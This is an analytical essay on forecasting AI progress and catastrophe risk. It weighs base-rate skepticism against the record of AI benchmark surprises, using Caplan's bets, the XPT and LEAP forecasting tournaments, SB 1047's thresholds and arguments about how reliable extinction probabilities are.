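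Alexander admits to making the opposite mistake about Joe Biden. Warnings in 2020 and 2022 that Biden had dementia had seemed wrong, so Alexander dismissed similar warnings in 2024. By his figures, an old man has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so there was about an 8% chance that Biden had developed it in the two years since Alexander last paid attention.

### The AI example

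Alexander applies the drug analogy to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that never became law. He imagines critics who say that AI safety advocates panicked about models trained with 10²³ computing operations, then 10²⁴, and are now panicking about 10²⁵. He thinks these critics are making the patient's mistake.

He gets the bill's threshold wrong, though this doesn't affect his argument. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the computing power he gives. A lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations applied only to developers who further trained a model the bill already covered. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable harms such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did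 $500 million of damage.

People still make the argument he attacks. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, lists earlier warnings about AI, including job losses and loss of control, and says none has come true. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller complains that people who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be able to claim, if it doesn't, that they were "90 percent right".

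Morgenthau's forecast is like the 90% theory, and it deserved to lose credibility. Mueller is also right that one safe decade can't refute a 10% forecast. Someone who began by thinking a 10% risk and no risk were equally likely would still give the 10% forecast about a 47% chance of being right after that decade. The forecast is therefore hard to test, but it could still be right.

The more serious objection is that Alexander's argument assumes what skeptics dispute, that the chance of a catastrophe keeps rising, so it can't refute them. He says that AI has to become powerful at some level of technology, and that it would be surprising if it still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. Most skeptics could agree with that and still deny that the chance keeps rising, perhaps because defences improve along with the models. To them, someone who warns about each new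 model looks more like Penny than like the doctor.

Someone who accepts the premise still has to decide what counts as the dose. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. SB 1047's main threshold would have missed those models. If models become more capable without using more computing power, a safe model at 10²⁶ operations is poor evidence that the next one trained with the same amount will be safe.

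OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds the measure excellent for research but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. One is that it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

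The drug analogy also leaves out the losses caused by caution. If each step carries a 2% chance of disaster, stopping is worthwhile only if the loss from stopping is less than 2% of the harm the disaster would do.

### How to reward honest warnings

Mowshowitz suggests several ways for the queen to keep her vulcanologists honest. One is to work out how often alarms ought to come and grow suspicious if too many years pass without one. Since the sign appears in 1% of years, an honest society has only about a 5% chance of reporting nothing for 300 years. That is a long wait, but comparing Brier scores would take ten thousand years. The cultists could still pass this test by raising a false alarm at random about once a century.

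Mowshowitz suggests a quicker test, in which someone occasionally dumps strange-smelling stuff next to the volcano to see who reports it. An honest observer who notices nine in ten of these planted smells has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row, while a cultist misses them all. The test shows who is watching the volcano, but not whether the smell predicts eruptions.

He also proposes three departments that don't talk to each other. If two warn the queen and the third doesn't, she punishes the third. This works only if at least two departments are honest. If all three consult the rock, they will never disagree. The queen would also have to stop punishing people for false alarms and have others judge whether the evidence justified each warning.

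Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a more elaborate use of separate teams, called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. Even on a question about engineered pandemics over the next 25 years, the teams can learn within days how well they predicted each other. If everyone expects the other team to study the question and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

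The obvious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that the teams are predicting opinions. Karger and colleagues accept that it involves no objective truth, and want people to treat it warily, as an imperfect proxy for accuracy. They say it agrees closely with ordinary accuracy scores, at least in the short run. They also recognise that teams could collude or settle on lazy guesses, and want ground rules that make this impractical or unattractive.

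On the island, two teams of cultists would each predict that the other will say 0%, and both would get perfect scores. An honest forecaster who knew that most of the other team were cultists would also have to say 0% to score well, even in a year when she believed the chance was 9%. Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy should keep out people who always say no, provided that the answer to the earlier questions was often yes. But it wouldn't show which of the remaining forecasters can tell a year with a 9% risk from an ordinary one.

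## Does the argument apply to forecasts about AI?

Alexander's essay never mentions AI, but it ends with a list of rules that are almost always right, and two of them closely fit the AI debate: "This new invention won't change everything" and "This potential threat won't destroy the world". Mowshowitz does discuss AI in *Rock is Strong*, where he lists unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work people can) as one of the few dangers big enough to change the calculation.

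The prediction that AI won't amount to much is separate from the prediction that it won't wipe out humanity, since AI could change everything without killing anyone. There is also more evidence for judging the first prediction. Exam results and benchmark scores arrive every few months, so people who said that AI wouldn't amount to much already have a track record. People who say that AI won't wipe out humanity will have a perfect record for as long as humanity survives, because nobody would be left to see the prediction fail.

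### Caplan's exam bet

The economist Bryan Caplan somewhat resembles Alexander's fictional futurist. He bets money against dramatic predictions, and by the start of 2023 he had won all of his settled public bets, more than 20 of them. Soon after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan (2023) wrote in *AI Bet!* that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. He also wrote that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, but he didn't say how he had arrived at that figure.

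Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet Caplan $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with Caplan as the grader. A reader commented that base rates don't help anyone spot a breakthrough early, because someone who relies on them "will always predict 'no'" and miss every technology that matters until it is obvious.

Within three months, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He at first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers, so he gave it an exam for a new course with no earlier exams to learn from. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that it got the highest mark in the class.

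Caplan said he had expected AI to get about half As and half Bs by 2029. An AI like that would get at least five As out of six about 11% of the time, so he should have thought he had roughly an 89% chance of winning. After GPT-4 got its first A, he put his chance at 10–15%. He hasn't conceded, and the bet has more than two years to run.

Caplan was badly wrong about the speed of progress, but he found out after only one exam. He used his base rate as a starting point, whereas the cultists on the island wouldn't have changed their answer. A rule that is right 95% of the time leaves room for updating. If 5% of hyped technologies deliver, evidence that is 19 times as likely for one that delivers as for one that doesn't brings the odds to even. The reader's objection applies to someone who stops at the base rate.

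### What the tournament forecasters missed

Caplan's case covers only one person and one kind of test. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gives a broader picture. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to the results AI went on to achieve.

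| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the results, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on the same general progress in language models, so the real factor is much smaller.

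Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the individual forecasters in both failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. A rule much like that of Alexander's futurist therefore did at least as well as individual experts in a properly scored contest. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. On green technology, more pessimistic forecasts were more accurate. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

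A rule that new technology disappoints would have done well on carbon capture and badly on AI, but the average score doesn't show this difference. Forecasters' overall scores would therefore have been little help in deciding whom to trust on AI.

A second algorithm, which extended the current trend, also beat the individual forecasters. It is as mechanical as the rock, but in a fast-moving field it predicts large changes. The median of all the forecasts did no better than the trend algorithm. It did slightly better than the no-change algorithm, though the evidence for this is weak.

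### Forecasters who changed their minds

Superforecasters have since raised their expectations a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025, the most common answer among superforecasters was that AI would matter about as much by 2040 as credit cards, a "technology of the decade". The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 their most common answer was "technology of the century", like electricity.

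The median superforecaster on the panel now gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that agreement happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, three years earlier than the median expert does.

These forecasts may still be lagging. The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About four-fifths of the expected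 rise had happened in under three weeks.

People who expect rapid progress can make the same mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for software tasks seemed clearly too conservative. A prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, though that was more ambiguous on a closer look.

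These people give probabilities and revise them, so they aren't relying on Alexander's rock, which has one fixed answer written on it. Their error has been to revise too slowly, which is a different fault from the one Alexander describes, and more data can correct it.

### What is left of "AI won't change much"

The dispute has partly moved from what AI can do to what it will do to the economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan still expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. He will pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if gross world product reaches four times or falls to half its 2024 level by the end of 2044. Otherwise Karnofsky will pay him $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, and Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost in every previous 20-year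 period.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a larger bet from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US income per person will grow at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it won't.

Caplan's bet is a good one for him if the chance of either extreme is below 17%, and Moll and Ho's is good for them if the chance of explosive growth is below 20%. The skeptics may be much more confident than that, but the bets don't require anything like 99.9% confidence. Winning also wouldn't show that AI hadn't changed much, since Caplan would win even if world output tripled by 2044.

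### From change to catastrophe

In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Estimates varied widely within each group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

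The institute checked whether participants with better short-run accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. This doesn't support the idea that people who underestimated AI's progress have also underestimated its dangers. But the accuracy measure included questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons, so this isn't a clean test of whether people who forecast AI more accurately are more worried about it.

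Whether the surprises about AI should raise someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on why the estimate was low. Suppose two people both put the risk at 0.1%. One thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone builds very powerful AI, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The other is certain that someone will build it and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it kills everyone. If powerful AI now looks inevitable, the first person's estimate should rise to 10%, and the second person's should stay at 0.1%.

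Superforecasters on LEAP now seem closer to the second position. Most of them expect AGI this century, and about 70% expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. Someone who wants to change their minds about catastrophe would need to argue about how powerful AI will behave and how well people will control it, rather than point to another benchmark that AI has beaten.

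Caplan also separates the two claims. In 2017 he paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms, with $250 paid upfront and $500 owed if Caplan wins. He grants that AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, and says this should make pessimists more confident that he will lose. But he still scoffs at the idea of extinction.

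These bets are weaker evidence of his confidence than they seem. If Caplan could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. The first bet is therefore worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of doom below about 35%. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan (2017) admits that he sees it mainly as a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. The bet can only improve his record, because nobody would be alive to count a loss.

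The problem is worse for people who give much lower numbers. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* gives a guess of one in ten million per year for the risk of human extinction over the next decade. Colbourn expects AGI within five years and thinks the chance of doom would then be about 90%. If humanity survives to the end of 2027, when the bet ends, Colbourn should lose some credibility. But survival would barely help distinguish one in ten million from 1%, since people giving either number would have expected it.

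### In defence of dismissing the case

Krueger, a machine learning researcher, takes existential risk ("x-risk") from AI seriously. His 2019 post, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, starts from the premise that nobody has time to examine every prediction of doom. He suggests that colleagues who ignore the subject may be right to, at least at first, because even hearing an argument out takes time and the case for AI takeover looks bad by several rules that usually work.

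He lists eight heuristics for dismissing warnings about AI: the people raising the alarm are outsiders; alarmists about new technology have a poor record; nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen; the idea comes from science fiction; no experiment could refute it; it is too extreme; the AI systems that researchers train are "dumb as doorknobs"; and the disaster is too far off to plan for.

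Some readers thought the list was unfair to skeptics. One, who identified as a fairly senior AGI safety researcher, complained that some of Krueger's rules were strawmen, since he himself didn't believe that only outsiders were worried. Another showed that "No experiment could refute it" becomes a serious objection if it means that research without quick feedback tends to go badly. That reader had stayed out of the field for years for this reason and still considered it a major difficulty. The rule could also mean that people should trust only claims that someone has already tested, which is hopeless when the test would be ruinous.

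Several of the rules relied on facts that have changed. The median AI expert in the XPT gave extinction a 3% chance, so the people who worry about it aren't all outsiders. Few researchers can still call their systems dumb as doorknobs after the Olympiad gold. It is harder to dismiss the risk as too far off when the median LEAP expert expects AGI around 2050. But the poor record of technological alarmists is still as good a reason for doubt as it was in 2019.

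Krueger's defence works for a busy researcher who has seen a few headlines about Elon Musk, but not for someone whose job is to assess the risk, for the same reason Alexander objects to paying the skeptic. Krueger sets a similar limit, since he thinks researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect.

### No reference class for extinction

One of these rules has a more quantitative version. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts should start from base rates, and that because the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the risk from technology should start from zero. It concedes that the past is only a limited guide. Taken literally, though, a starting probability of zero is like the rock in Alexander's essay, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can ever raise it. Zero is also the only base rate anyone could observe,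 since human extinction would leave no observers.

A standard way to avoid an estimate of zero is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a first event after n cases without one at 1 in n + 2. If the cases are the roughly 300,000 years of human history, the rule gives a chance of extinction between now and 2100 of about 0.025%. If they are, say, ten world-changing technologies that humanity has survived, the chance that the next one is fatal is 1 in 12, or about 8%. These two estimates differ only because they use different reference classes, and both XPT medians fall between them.

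Narayanan and Kapoor think that no choice is defensible. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways. One is to point to similar past events, but the candidates, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to derive it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. There is no such theory for AI.

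The last way to justify a forecast is to rely on the forecaster's track record. But an excellent record on elections is no reason to believe a forecaster who says aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities, and in particular shouldn't restrict AI development because of them.

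The argument is equally persuasive against anyone who presents 10% or 0.01% as a measurement, because if past events can't support the high number, they can't support the low one either. A skeptic's good record on overhyped gadgets is no more relevant to forecasting extinction than a record on elections is to forecasting aliens. A reader made this point in the comments by asking how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

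They partly answer this in a footnote. They discuss only reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as the appeal of AI research to people who think AI will be enormously powerful. They leave out reasons for underestimation because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding when a government may use force. But it doesn't affect how likely the disaster is, and someone who accepts it should be unsure about the risk rather than confident that it is small.

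They also favor the lower estimates in places. They say that if anyone must use the XPT estimates, the superforecasters' are preferable, because past research found that subject experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The XPT questions that later resolved don't support this. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on the AI questions.

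Another of their readers saw a problem with relying on a low forecast even if it is correct. The chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity may be low partly because people would try to deflect it, so the low chance would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the chance for AI at 0.38% may be assuming that companies and governments will take precautions. If they take fewer precautions because of the forecast, that assumption no longer holds.

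### Alexander and the treaty

In July 2026, Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI forecasting systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from the institute's own benchmark.

Alexander asked two of these systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. One answered 1% and the other 2.2%. These answers were unwelcome because his movement had recently put a great deal of money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that this was not the kind of question AI forecasters are good at, and noted that AI experts had previously beaten superforecasters at predicting how AI would develop.

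The XPT benchmark questions provide some evidence for his view, since they show the gap he describes, and his reasoning is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about elections and aliens. He could have added that the two answers count for less than two independent opinions, since such systems usually run on similar frontier models and may share the rule that ambitious treaties don't happen.

But whether the US and China will sign a treaty depends on diplomacy as well as AI. Superforecasters made their reputation on questions such as whether two countries will go to war, and the treaty question is much closer to those than to questions about human extinction. The experts' advantage in forecasting mathematics benchmarks doesn't obviously carry over to forecasting a treaty.

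Alexander could have accepted the forecast and still supported the campaign. If the treaty would prevent a large enough disaster, even a small increase in the treaty's chances could be worth the money, and a forecast of 1% doesn't measure how much the money would raise them. His post is about how stubbornly other people will ignore AI forecasters, and he admits that his own response is "a bad look": "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview."
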